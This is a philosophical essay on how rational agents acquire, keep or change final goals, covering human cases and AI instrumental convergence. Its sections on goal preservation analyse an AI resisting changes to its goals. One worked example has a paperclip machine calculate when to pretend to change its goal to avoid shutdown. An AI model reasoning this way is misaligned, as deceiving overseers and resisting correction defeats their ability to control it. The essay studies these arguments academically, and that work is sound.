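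Garver points out that this may not always be welcome. People who hold a goal for reasons may later find better reasons to give it up, and some would feel safer accepting the goal without reasons.

Richardson's method lets Kate change her final goals, but she judges each change by how well it fits with her other goals. If a cruel man's goals fit together well, the method gives him no reason to become kinder. Two versions of a goal may also fit equally well, and then Kate has to choose between them some other way. Of the methods so far, this one comes closest to rearranging what a person already wants.

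### Learning from experience

Kate will also discover things about surgery that she couldn't have worked out beforehand. Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, argues that people learn what is worth wanting from experience, much as they learn facts by looking. He describes Michelle, whose company looks after plants in offices. To avoid the expense of replacing a tree that had lost nearly all its leaves, she tried to revive it. The tree recovered, and Michelle found the work thrilling and decided that her next job would also involve caring for living things.

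His other example is Pat, who worked as a waitress in New York while trying to become a dancer. She kept losing jobs, couldn't pay her rent and cried all the time, but it took her a long time to understand why. On the first day of another waitressing job, she quit before taking an order. She now works for an architect and dances in the evenings.

Millgram thinks Michelle's pleasure was a sign that the work was worth doing, not what she was after. A hedonist would say that she wanted pleasure all along and found a new way to get it. Millgram compares her pleasure to the certainty we feel when we open a refrigerator and see milk inside. Investigating something usually leaves us more certain, but certainty isn't the aim. If it were, we could spend our time with persuasive salesmen and believe whatever they told us. In the same way, someone who wanted only pleasure wouldn't really care about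 the trees.

Suppose Kate finds her first few operations absorbing, even when she is tired and the work is difficult. She concludes that surgery is worth doing. Millgram later called this kind of reasoning practical induction, because it moves from particular experiences to a general conclusion about what is worth wanting.

In a review of Millgram's *Practical Induction*, Buckareff considers a simpler explanation. Kate may have used her experiences to predict that she will enjoy surgery, and she already wanted to do things she enjoys. That would explain her decision without her having reasoned her way to a new goal. Millgram replies that people entering an unfamiliar area of life often have no existing desire that matches what they learn there. Buckareff isn't sure that this answers the objection. A general wish to do enjoyable things would match almost any discovery of this kind. But Michelle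 says that she wants to tend trees, which isn't the same as wanting to get pleasure from tending them.

I would press the comparison with the refrigerator harder.

If Kate thinks there is milk in the refrigerator, its contents make her right or wrong. Pleasure can mislead people too, as Millgram admits in the case of drug addicts, but it is less clear what it misleads them about. Realists can say that the drug isn't worth wanting, while Humeans have to say that it conflicts with other things the addict wants or will want later.

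On either view, Kate has acquired a desire that none of her earlier desires implied, so experience can change her desires more than Richardson's method can. Which desires she acquires still depends on what she is disposed to enjoy. A trainee who found the same operations tedious would draw the opposite conclusion.

### Nozick's conditions on preferences

Robert Nozick proposed in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that rational preferences should meet conditions beyond the standard axioms. For example, people should prefer, other things being equal, to have what they need to make choices, such as life and a working mind. This condition seems to count against Hume's person who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, since nobody could choose anything afterwards.

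Another condition is that anyone who prefers x to y should have a reason for preferring x, have a reason for wanting that preference, or be willing to switch for a small gain. Quinn's man who turns on radios for no reason should therefore be willing to stop for a few dollars. Nozick also thought that a preference should survive learning what caused it. If Kate stopped wanting to be a surgeon once she realised she was trying to impress a friend, her preference would fail this test.

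These conditions exclude some preferences that satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but not every strange goal. The paperclip machine has good reason to preserve its ability to make choices, because that lets it make more paperclips. It has no further reason to prefer paperclips to staples, so it should be willing to switch for a small gain. But it counts only extra paperclips as a gain, and switching would leave it with fewer. The condition is much more useful for criticising people, because they nearly always care about something besides the goal in question.

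### What would we want if we knew more?

Kate may have chosen surgery without knowing enough about it or thinking for long enough. Some philosophers therefore hold that a person's real values are those they would have with full information and careful reflection. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that what people have reason to do is what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, meaning that they knew all the relevant facts, had no false beliefs and reasoned well.

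The question is what this improved self would want the actual person to do, not what it would do itself. In an example Smith borrows from Gary Watson, a man has lost a game of squash and is so angry that he might hit his opponent. A calmer version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would want the angry man to leave the court.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) uses a similar idea to describe what a very powerful AI should do. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. He proposes that the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". In his proposal, the AI should act on the wishes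 they would then share.

People's desires, as well as their beliefs, could change if they became more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, the idea of killing Steve would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder isn't part of Fred's volition.

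Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust such a prediction. Spread measures how unpredictable Fred's future wishes are. Muddle measures how much they contradict one another, for example if he would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

The AI should need more certainty to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not encouraging everyone to fill their lives with them. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

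### Where reflection leads

A person may have many improved versions, and these may want different things. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that we have no neutral way to decide which of them to follow. Fred's case is easy because he knows what he wants and lacks only one fact. But most people's values are confused, and reflection is supposed to sort them out, so we can't pick the right method of reflection by checking that it leaves their values unchanged.

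A person with full information might also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny machines, and it can't explain why in terms he would understand. It warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he became this being, but he can't tell from that whether it has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

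The order in which people learn things could also affect the final goals they end up with. Suppose Kate gives her own happiness a weight of ½ and other people's happiness the rest. Reading a certain novel would move the weight on her own happiness halfway towards 1, and a month in a poor hospital would move it halfway towards 0. That weight would end up at ⅜ if she read the novel first and ⅝ if she went to the hospital first.

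| Order | Start | After the first experience | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, then hospital | ½ | ¾ | ⅜ |
| Hospital, then novel | ½ | ¼ | ⅝ |

Kate has the same experiences in both cases, but puts herself first only if she reads the novel last. Repeating the experiences wouldn't help, because the weight would end up alternating between ⅓ and ⅔. We could take an average, but then we would have to justify averaging.

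Carlsmith considers several ways to choose a method of reflection. The facts alone can't settle the choice, because we can't learn from them how much weight to give simple principles that conflict with our intuitions. In physics, we can prefer methods that tend to lead to the truth. But if a person's real values are whatever reflection produces, there is no truth about them until we have chosen the method, so we can't choose it this way.

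We could instead use the method of reflection that people now favour. Yudkowsky does this when he says that the AI should extrapolate our wishes in the way we wish it to. But people may have conflicting wishes about how to reflect, and it isn't clear why these wishes should override all their other wishes.

The remaining option is to use whatever method people would favour after ideal reflection. This is circular, like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one using the best voting system. This option also excludes very little. If someone brainwashed Kate into caring only about paperclips, she might be grateful to them for showing her what matters.

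One reply is that different methods might lead to the same conclusions. Smith expected fully rational people to agree about what to do in any given situation, but knowing all the facts doesn't seem to guarantee this. Carlsmith allows that there may be partial agreement. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so he can reasonably count that as a mistake. Yudkowsky's plan also relies on partial agreement, since it leaves decisions open where people's future wishes are unpredictable.

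Idealisation works well when people are mistaken about how to get what they want. When their values conflict, favouring one over another requires a method that somebody has to choose. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values, and can treat their imagined wiser selves as advisers whose advice they may reject.

### Adopting a life goal

Lukas Gloor, who has written about metaethics for the effective altruism community, also doubts that reflection will always make one answer stand out. Some people might argue for deferring to reflection anyway, because they will learn something important if different methods of reflection agree, and lose nothing if the methods disagree, since no answer was better than the others. Gloor replies that people with firm convictions do have something to lose, because reflection might lead them to abandon a goal they think is worth fighting for.

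On Gloor's account, people adopt life goals and need not discover them. A life goal is a final goal that someone pursues strategically. They look for better ways to achieve it, try not to lose sight of it, and don't confine it to one part of their life. A doctor who cares about saving lives at work, but never considers how else she could save them, has what Gloor calls a life plan. If she chose her specialty, hospital and charitable donations to save as many lives as she could, saving lives would be her life goal.

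People may adopt a life goal because it meets a need, such as the need for status, but they can then come to value the goal for its own sake, as Kate did with surgery. A life goal doesn't have to be an outcome to maximise. Gloor suggests that Achilles wanted to live up to the ideal of the bravest warrior, which would explain why he never calculated whether a battle was worth the risk. Deferring to an idealised self, by doing whatever one would want after long reflection, is also a goal that a person can adopt or decline.

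Gloor expects life goals to differ, because people differ in temperament, experience and what they find meaningful. He still thinks some goals are open to criticism. For example, a woman with agoraphobia might make it her life goal to spend happy moments close to her house. This looks more like a way of coping with fear than something she wants for its own sake, though Gloor finds it hard to say exactly what makes a goal unhealthy. He is strongly inclined to respect people's life goals, but less so if they have never seriously considered the alternatives and the goal is making them unhappy. Her friends could remind her of places she used to want to see and people she misses, but they would have much less to appeal to if she cared about nothing outside her home.

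## Does a rational agent have reason to keep its goals?

Kate acquired new final goals and seemed no less rational for it. Many writers on AI, however, expect a capable machine to protect its final goals from change. They call this goal preservation.

Suppose the paperclip machine will run for ten days and can make ten paperclips a day. Before it starts, it can switch to valuing staples, and it would then make ten staples a day instead. It expects 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal and none if it switches, so keeping its goal is better, judged by the goal it has now. As Omohundro put it in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the best way to maximise your utility is to maximise it, "not some other utility". He imagines an agent that loves books until someone gives it the goal of burning them. If the agent had foreseen the change, it would have tried to prevent it.

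Bostrom reaches the same conclusion as part of his instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some instrumental goals, such as survival and goal preservation, would be useful to agents with many different final goals, in many different situations.

The case for goal preservation depends on how the machine scores what happens after the switch. Write V₀ for its present goal and sₜ for what happens on day t. The argument assumes that the machine maximises

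V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + … + V₀(s₁₀),

so that its present goal covers all ten days. A different machine might maximise

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + … + V₁₀(s₁₀),

where Vₜ is whichever goal it has on day t. Suppose each machine can also switch to valuing grains of sand, and there is a beach nearby with a billion of them.

| Choice | Score by present goal | Score by the goal it has on each day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep valuing paperclips | 100 | 100 |
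| Switch to staples | 0 | 100 |
| Switch to grains of sand | 0 | At least a billion |

The second machine has no reason to prefer paperclips to staples or sand. It would adopt whatever goal was easiest to satisfy, so it would be useless for making paperclips.

Omohundro's chess robot keeps a count of the games it has won. If its utility is the number stored there, it can stop playing chess and just raise the number. The robot still has the goal its designers gave it, a high count, though it can look as if its goal has changed. The designers wanted it to win games and didn't foresee that it could raise the count directly.

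*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, sets out the argument in its strictest form. The paper argues that an agent will never choose actions that would alter its utility function if it cares only about maximising that function and can predict which actions would alter it.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to keep their goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On the first evening she can press a button to preserve this goal; otherwise, she will wake up without it. She doesn't press the button, and the next day she doesn't finish the wall.

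It is hard to identify a time when Marian had a goal and failed to take the means to it. She painted on the first day, when she wanted a blue wall, and didn't paint on the second, when she no longer wanted one. Southan and colleagues conclude that an agent can abandon a goal without ever violating instrumental rationality. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so Marian could rationally have pressed the button, but they deny that rationality required her to.

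If Marian had a good reason to want the wall blue, we could criticise her for giving up a worthwhile goal. But Omohundro and Bostrom can't make this criticism, because their argument is supposed to apply to any final goal, including those that nobody has a reason to adopt.

The obvious reply is that Marian was irrational on the first evening. She still wanted the wall to be blue and knew it wouldn't be unless she pressed the button, so pressing it was a necessary means to her goal, just like buying paint.

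Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that agents normally shouldn't deprive themselves of means they will need. If Marian had thrown away her brushes that evening, she would have woken up wanting to paint and been unable to. But they think it is different when the means she gives up is the goal itself. By the time Marian leaves the wall unfinished, a blue wall is no longer her goal, so she never fails to achieve a goal she has.

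One critic answers that instrumental irrationality is failing to take the necessary means to a goal, whether or not the goal is achieved. This seems right. Someone who wants her wall painted but never buys paint is irrational, even if a neighbour happens to paint it for her. Nor is it irrational to take every sensible step and fail through bad luck.

A case in which the goal ends for another reason supports the critic. Suppose a father wants his children to have enough money after he dies, but lets his life insurance lapse. His goal will go unmet only when he is dead and no longer has any goals, yet he seems irrational on the day he lets the policy lapse. Southan and colleagues could say that he never abandoned his goal, and that it is still his in some sense after his death. Whether or not that is right, we can criticise him because he wanted his children to have the money when he let the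 policy lapse.

Other critics think the timing problem affects only very short-sighted agents. Suppose the paperclip machine cares only about today's paperclips. It can make ten in either of two ways, one of which will also make it value cakes instead of paperclips from tomorrow on. It has no reason to avoid that way. But a machine that cares about the total over ten days does have a reason, because it expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal and only ten if it doesn't. Even a machine that cared only about today and tomorrow would have a reason to keep its goal.

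In reply, the paper claims only that even a far-sighted agent wouldn't be instrumentally irrational if it gave up its goal. It makes no claim about any particular utility function and doesn't predict what agents will do. The disagreement is then about what it means to have a goal. If a goal is only an end that an agent intends to bring about, the agent can drop the intention, and nothing it still intends counts against doing so. The wide-scope requirement, which agents can satisfy by giving up an end, fits this view well. But if Marian also wants the wall to be blue tomorrow, whatever she intends by then, that desire counts against giving up the goal.

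The paperclip machine is like Marian with the desire, because its utility function scores the whole future. So the timing problem does little to show that this machine could rationally switch to staples. The problem is a better objection to the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals, since some agents may have goals that don't cover what happens after they lose them.

We might also say that Marian was irrational over the two days as a whole, even if she wasn't irrational at any moment. Sergio Tenenbaum argues in *Rational Powers in Action* that this is possible. Matthias Haase objects that, on Tenenbaum's theory, it seems instrumentally irrational to abandon all one's particular ends. Marian gave up only one, and people give up half-written novels without being irrational. If leaving something unfinished were enough to make her irrational, they would be irrational too.

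Even if Southan and colleagues are right, AI systems might keep their goals for other reasons. Developers might build systems that judge the future by their present values, because people roughly do this and because nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that work differently. Southan finds this plausible but notes that it relies on assumptions about how AI will be built, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to cover any likely superintelligence, however unfamiliar.

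### When changing a goal serves it

An agent that judges everything by its present goal may still have reason to change that goal. Omohundro mentions three such cases. First, the agent might have a peculiar goal that refers to itself, such as maximising the time during which the utility function stored inside the agent has the value zero. Second, it might need the storage space taken up by a part of its utility function that it never expects to use. Third, it might want to deter an attacker, so it makes itself value revenge, even when revenge harms it, and shows the attacker that it has done so. Omohundro credits this third case to Carl Shulman.

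Cooperation, like deterrence, can give an agent a reason to change its goals. Suppose people discover what the paperclip machine wants and will probably shut it down. It could promise to look after them, but they wouldn't believe it, because they know it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. It could pretend to have changed its goal, or it could really change it to give equal weight to paperclips and people's welfare, and would then make only 50 paperclips.

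| Choice | Chance of shutdown | Paperclips if it runs | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its goal openly | 90% | 100 | 10 |
| Pretend to change | 60% | 100 | 40 |
| Really change | 0% | 50 | 50 |

Judged by its original goal, the machine should really change. If its chance of being caught pretending were below 50%, it should pretend instead.

An agent could serve its present goal better by adopting a different one, even though it could apparently take the same actions without changing, because others respond to the goal itself. The machine benefits from changing only because people can at least partly see what it values and can affect how many paperclips it makes. A machine much more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change. One that had to compete with many equally powerful machines might trade away most of its original goal to survive.

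Once the machine's goal has changed, the usual argument for keeping a goal applies to the new one. The machine now values people's welfare, so it would count a return to its old goal as a loss, even if people could no longer shut it down. It might even search its own code for a hidden program that would restore the old goal.

A machine that could make a resolute choice wouldn't have to change its goal. If people knew that it would keep its promise even when its present preferences favoured breaking it, the promise alone would be enough. It would still have to convince them that it was resolute, which might be just as hard as convincing them that it had changed its goal.

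### How strong is the reason?

These exceptions show that goal preservation isn't universal, but the instrumental convergence thesis is only that it is widespread. To find out how widespread it is, Gallow (2023), in *Instrumental Convergence?*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He represents the desires she might have as functions that assign a number to every way the world could be, and supposes that one function is picked at random. He then describes a decision and asks how likely a rational Sia would be to choose each option.

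Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later. He doesn't find a bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or acquiring resources. A critic objected that his models don't include actions like these and mostly ignore how an agent can put itself in a better position for later. If so, it isn't surprising that he found no bias towards them. The objection doesn't affect his finding about desire preservation.

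A simple case shows how a bias towards keeping one's desires can arise. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and later choose between outcomes A and B, or let them change and later choose between C and D. She has no idea what her new desires would be. We pick her present utility for each outcome at random between 0 and 1.

If she keeps her desires, she will get whichever of A and B she now likes better, which has an average utility of ⅔. If she lets them change, she is equally likely to get C or D, so the average is ½. She will prefer to keep her desires whenever the better of A and B has a higher utility than the average of C and D. The probability of this is 17/24, or about 71%.

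The calculation assumes that Sia is what Gallow calls a sophisticated chooser, who acts on whatever desires she has at the time. If she were instead a resolute chooser, who follows her plan even after her desires change, she could decide in advance to take the better of C and D. Both options would then be worth ⅔ on average, and she would be equally likely to prefer either. Much of her reason to preserve her desires therefore comes from expecting to act on any new ones.

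Some desires give an agent reason to let its goals change. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it changes her goal to pressing the right button as often as possible, and pressing the right button changes her goal back. She can keep her present goal only by never pressing the left button. If she does press it, she will alternate between the two buttons, so five of her first ten presses will be on the left.

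Even when keeping a goal would be useful, trying to keep it may not be rational. Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. Similarly, suppose a fault has a 5% chance of making the paperclip machine value staples from the start. A safeguard that removed this risk would save it five paperclips on average. If building the safeguard used enough wire for eight paperclips, the machine shouldn't build it.

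Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence*, asks the more basic question of what counts as promoting a goal. Nearly everyone agrees that agents have an instrumental reason to do something exactly when it promotes one of their goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. We need an answer to Sharadin's question before we can apply this principle to a superintelligent machine.

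Sharadin mainly disputes Bostrom's claim that almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. He argues that neither accounts based on probability nor accounts based on how well an action fits a goal support it.

If promoting a goal means making the agent more likely to achieve it, then whether preserving a goal promotes it also depends on what we compare it with. Doing nothing promotes the making of paperclips compared with deliberately switching to staples, because the machine will probably go on valuing paperclips. Building the safeguard promotes it compared with doing nothing, but only slightly. The comparison between 100 paperclips and none gives the machine a strong reason not to abandon its goal. It doesn't show that the machine has a strong reason to guard against every small risk of change, let alone to fight anyone who might change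 it.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point about Gallow's finding that Sia would favour having more choices later. It says that an agent could value its options, as people do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe in order to keep them.

Agents with several goals raise a further difficulty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals as a whole. The same is true of preserving a goal. For example, a man might want to win chess tournaments and spend time with his children. If he keeps loving chess, he will probably win more tournaments but see less of his children. Depending on how much he cares about each, he may have reason to let his love of chess fade.

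### When the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent can also lose a goal without anyone trying to change it. In 2011, Peter de Blanc described how this can happen when an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not contain those things.

Suppose the paperclip machine at first recognises objects only by their outline. Everything it has seen with the outline of a paperclip could also hold sheets of paper together, so it has never had to distinguish the two features. Then it learns about atoms and forces, and discovers that its wire could make either 100 ordinary paperclips or 1,000 very thin ones too weak to hold anything. It should make the thin ones if its goal was about the outline, and the ordinary ones if its goal was about holding paper.

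The machine can't settle this by asking which reading would produce more paperclips, because each reading counts paperclips differently and comes out ahead by its own count. The comparison that favoured paperclips over staples gives an agent a reason to keep its goal, but it doesn't show which of the two readings would count as keeping it.

People face the same problem when they learn that something they cared about isn't what they thought. They can choose the interpretation of the goal that fits best with their other goals, as Richardson recommends. The paperclip machine has no other goals, so it might have to divide its wire between the two kinds or let its designers decide what they had meant.

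### Minds without one fixed goal

All these arguments assume an agent that already has a definite final goal and judges the future by it. They explain why such an agent might stay that way, but not why a capable mind would be that way in the first place.

One answer is that unstable goals waste effort. Suppose an assistant program prioritizes speed in the mornings and saving money in the evenings. Every morning it pays $20 for express delivery, and every evening it cancels the order for a $5 fee. At either time, it has reason to prevent the other set of priorities from taking over. It could also settle on a compromise, such as using express delivery only for urgent parcels. Either way, its goals would become more stable. It doesn't need a stable goal beforehand to have reason to make this change, because stopping the cycle would serve either set of priorities better.

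But goals that vary don't always conflict. Someone may be competitive at a chess club and generous at home, and would gain little by turning these attitudes into a single goal for every situation. A system that learns from experience might similarly acquire many values, each guiding it in the situations where it learned that value. The pressure towards stability applies only where these values conflict and the system can act to resolve the conflict.

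Such a system might have reason to acquire new values. Suppose a woman has learned not to steal, not to hurt people and to be kind to those she meets. These values give her little guidance in choosing between two charities that work abroad. She might adopt the principle of helping as many people as possible, and then find that it would sometimes permit stealing. She could restrict the principle to charity, revise it or give it up. In each case, she would be changing what she values partly to protect the values she already had.

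The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it by observing them. Such a machine would welcome correction while it was still learning, but correction would change only its estimate of what people want, not its final goal of giving it to them. If someone offered to make it value paperclips instead, it would have the usual reason to refuse, since it would then stop pursuing the goal it has now.

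Training can also change a system's values whether or not the system would have chosen the change. Its reasons for keeping its goals make a difference only if it can foresee the change and influence it. An agent could therefore have a good reason to keep its goals and still lose them.

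## How should an agent choose when its values will change?

People who expect to lose a goal sometimes try to limit what they can do later. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, whatever he says later. In middle age he loses his ideals, asks for her consent to revoke the document, and tells her he releases her from her promise.

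We usually think that people can release us from promises we made to them, as long as nothing is clouding their judgement. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend can ignore the smoker's begging because addiction is clouding his judgement. But the landowner is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that his wife may still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married, who seems to her to be gone. On this view, the landowner is only that man's "later self", and he can't release her from the promise, just as he couldn't release her from a promise to someone who had died.

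This way of talking is awkward, because if the landowner isn't the man who received the promise, we might wonder whether he is the man she married. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complex than Parfit thinks, and that living in his world may be much harder than he allows.

Even if the young man and the landowner are the same person, the young man still has to decide now what will happen to the land. It isn't obvious why the ideals he has today should count for more than those he will have for the rest of his life.

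### Cups now or paperclips later

Suppose a machine values only cups until the end of December and only paperclips from then on. It knows this and can't prevent it. In December it must commit its materials to making either 10 cups straight away or 30 paperclips in January.

The machine could serve only the values it has now, and so make the cups, because it doesn't care about paperclips yet. In people, this policy can look foolish. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the rides today, but he probably won't at ninety. If he considered only how much he loves thrills now, he might pay. He can avoid this mistake if he also cares now about whether his older self enjoys things, but the machine has no such concern.

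The machine could instead give equal weight to the values it holds in each period. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that the present is only one time among others, so people should already take account of reasons they will have later. Philosophers call equal concern for all parts of one's life temporal neutrality. According to *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, this is one of the few things Rawls and Sidgwick agree on.

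But we can accept that next year's toothache matters as much as today's without accepting that next year's ideals do. The young Russian objects to his later values because he thinks they are corrupt, not because they are later.

Pettigrew himself proposes combining the values a person has at different times, but not always equally. He compares a person to a university, which lasts a long time but is made up of different people. A person is similarly made up of past, present and future selves, and the present self decides for them all. It should use its own beliefs about what will happen and a weighted average of all the selves' utilities.

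To apply either of the last two answers, we need to know how much a cup matters to the machine in December compared with a paperclip in January. Suppose one cup matters as much as two paperclips.

| Weight on December's values | Score for 10 cups | Score for 30 paperclips | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (present values only) | 20 | 0 | Cups |
| 50% (equal weight) | 10 | 15 | Paperclips |
| 70% | 14 | 9 | Cups |

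More generally, if one cup matters as much as k paperclips and December's values have a weight of w, the machine should make cups when 10kw is greater than 30(1 − w), or

k × w/(1 − w) > 3.

If k is 2, cups are the better choice only when w is above 0.6, but if k is 4, they are better even with equal weights. The choice depends only on the product of k and w/(1 − w), so doubling the importance of a cup has the same effect as doubling the ratio of the weights. Equal weights therefore don't determine the choice until we have found k in some other way.

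The machine wouldn't have this problem if it had always had a single utility function that counted cups made in December and paperclips made in January. Its preferences would then set the exchange rate between cups and paperclips, but its values would never change.

### Finding an exchange rate

We can't use the von Neumann-Morgenstern method to find k, just as we couldn't use it to find which of two travellers would gain more from a trip to Bangkok. Pettigrew needs some other basis for k, and he thinks one exists because he takes utility to be the strength of a desire. But it is difficult to measure the desires of two selves on the same scale.

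One proposal is to give each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. Ten cups would then matter as much as 30 paperclips, so k would be 3 and equal weights would produce a tie. But if the machine could also have received enough wire for 300 paperclips, 30 paperclips would have a utility of only 0.1, and k would rise to 30. Pettigrew makes the same objection with the example of a man who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes his worst outcome and raises the utility of everything else, including lemon ice cream, but imagining something worse doesn't make his ice cream better.

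The economist John Harsanyi suggested using empathy to ask whether we would rather be one person in one situation or another person in another, and to compare gambles between such lives. People might find this easier with their own future selves than with strangers, but the hardest choices are often those in which they can't imagine what they will become.

We could also look for something both selves value. Suppose the machine would give up one cup for an hour of repairs in December, and two paperclips for an hour of repairs in January. If the hour matters equally to it in both months, then k is 2. Knowing k is enough for the machine to choose, because its values will change whatever it does, so adding 100 to all of January's utilities would raise both options by the same amount.

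It isn't enough when the choice itself determines the later values. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She likes to direct her own work, which a police officer has little chance to do, but she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. Suppose conservation work has a utility of 5 for her now and later, while police work has a utility of 3 now and 10 once she has adapted. If her present self has a weight of w, she should join the police when

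3w + 10(1 − w) > 5,

which means when w is below 5/7. If we lowered the whole of the adapted officer's scale by 4, police work would have a later utility of 6, and w would have to be below ⅓. The conservation officer's scale would stay the same, so the change would affect only one option.

Pettigrew's solution is to compare differences in utility. Suppose that, by Aneri's present values, life as a police officer has a utility of 3 if she eats chocolate ice cream and 2 if she eats vanilla. She might judge that adapting to the job would raise the utility of the life with chocolate by exactly the difference between the two flavours, which would make its later utility 4. A second such judgement would fix the rest of her scale as an officer. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make these comparisons, but Aneri would have to make them before she had ever been a police officer.

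### How much should later selves count?

Even with an exchange rate, equal weights have a consequence that Pettigrew finds monstrous. Suppose someone lives in an oppressive society and can either work to improve it or train themselves to like it as it is.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve society | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Learn to like it | 2 | 2 | 12 | 5⅓ |

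With equal weights, they should learn to like it, even though they could have made it better. This goes further than the Stoics, who advised people to adjust their desires to what they couldn't change.

Pettigrew therefore lets people give more weight to selves with whom they have a stronger connection. Two selves can be connected by shared memories and beliefs, by similar values, or by sacrifices one made that benefited the other. The young Russian could then give his later self less weight. In a similar case of Pettigrew's, Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity but expects to want the money for his children when he retires. The more extreme his later values become, the further they are from his present ones, and the less weight they get. If only the intensity of his later desire mattered, a selfish enough older Fernando would always outweigh his present self.

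This protects bad ideals just as well as good ones. A cruel young man who expects to become kind could discount his kinder future self on the same grounds. We may want to say that kindness is better than cruelty, but we can't establish that by measuring the distance between utility functions. The rule also moves Pettigrew's answer part of the way back towards serving only present values.

Its weights also shift over time. If the cups machine always gave 70% to its present values, it would choose cups in December and, if the materials were still unused, paperclips in January. Someone could profit from changes like this. In Pettigrew's example, a friend has spare tickets for two musicals. In the morning Pettigrew pays a little to get *Hamilton* rather than *In the Heights*, and in the afternoon he pays again to swap it for *In the Heights*, which he could have had for free.

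Pettigrew denies that this makes him irrational. He had no reason to expect those offers, and having preferences that would lose money in some situation is different from choosing to lose it. The academic with three contracts held all her circular preferences at once, whereas he has changed his mind. We could prevent such losses by fixing the weights for life, but he thinks the only principled way to do that is to make them equal. People would then have to give as much weight to a self fifty years away, who may seem like a stranger, as to their present self, and might feel that their decisions were no longer their own. *Prudence and Authenticity* discusses the same conflict between caring equally about every part of one's life and living by one's present ideals.

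### Choices that determine what we will prefer

Sometimes every option leads to regret. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines someone who will prefer being single if they marry, and being married if they stay single. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* suggests this could happen because marriage might give them such high standards that their own marriage fell short, while single life would leave them with standards low enough for a marriage to meet easily. We can't settle the choice by asking which life they prefer, because the answer depends on which life they lead.

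Suppose we can put all their attitudes on one scale.

| | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being single |
|---|---|---|
| If they marry | 4 | 6 |
| If they stay single | 3 | 1 |

Whichever they choose, they will wish they had chosen differently. Bykvist answers that we should count only how people feel about a life while they are leading it, not how they would have felt about it if they had never led it. So we compare the 4 they would give marriage if married with the 1 they would give single life if single, and they should marry.

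Pettigrew defends this comparison with a simpler case. One pill makes people love lemon sorbet, and chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes them hate both, but chocolate slightly less. A café offers the first pill with sorbet or the second with chocolate. Its customers will prefer chocolate whichever pill they take, but they should obviously choose the sorbet, since they will love it.

Unlike Bykvist, he also counts what people want before they choose. His example is Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a high risk of cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the virus will be gone. If she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait, but if she waits, she will be just as glad to have the other child. Her later attitudes therefore favour both choices equally, so her present preference for waiting decides between them.

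Bykvist asks what is good for the person choosing, and his rule fits that question well. It is less suitable for the young Russian. He may well be happier as a landowner who likes owning land, but he isn't asking which life he will enjoy.

How long someone holds each set of values also matters. *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, which builds on Bykvist's work, treats "selves" as the periods in which someone's values stay the same, and assumes for simplicity that all the periods are equally long. But the young Russian might be a socialist for ten years and a contented landowner for forty. If every year counted equally, his later values would probably outweigh his socialist ideals.

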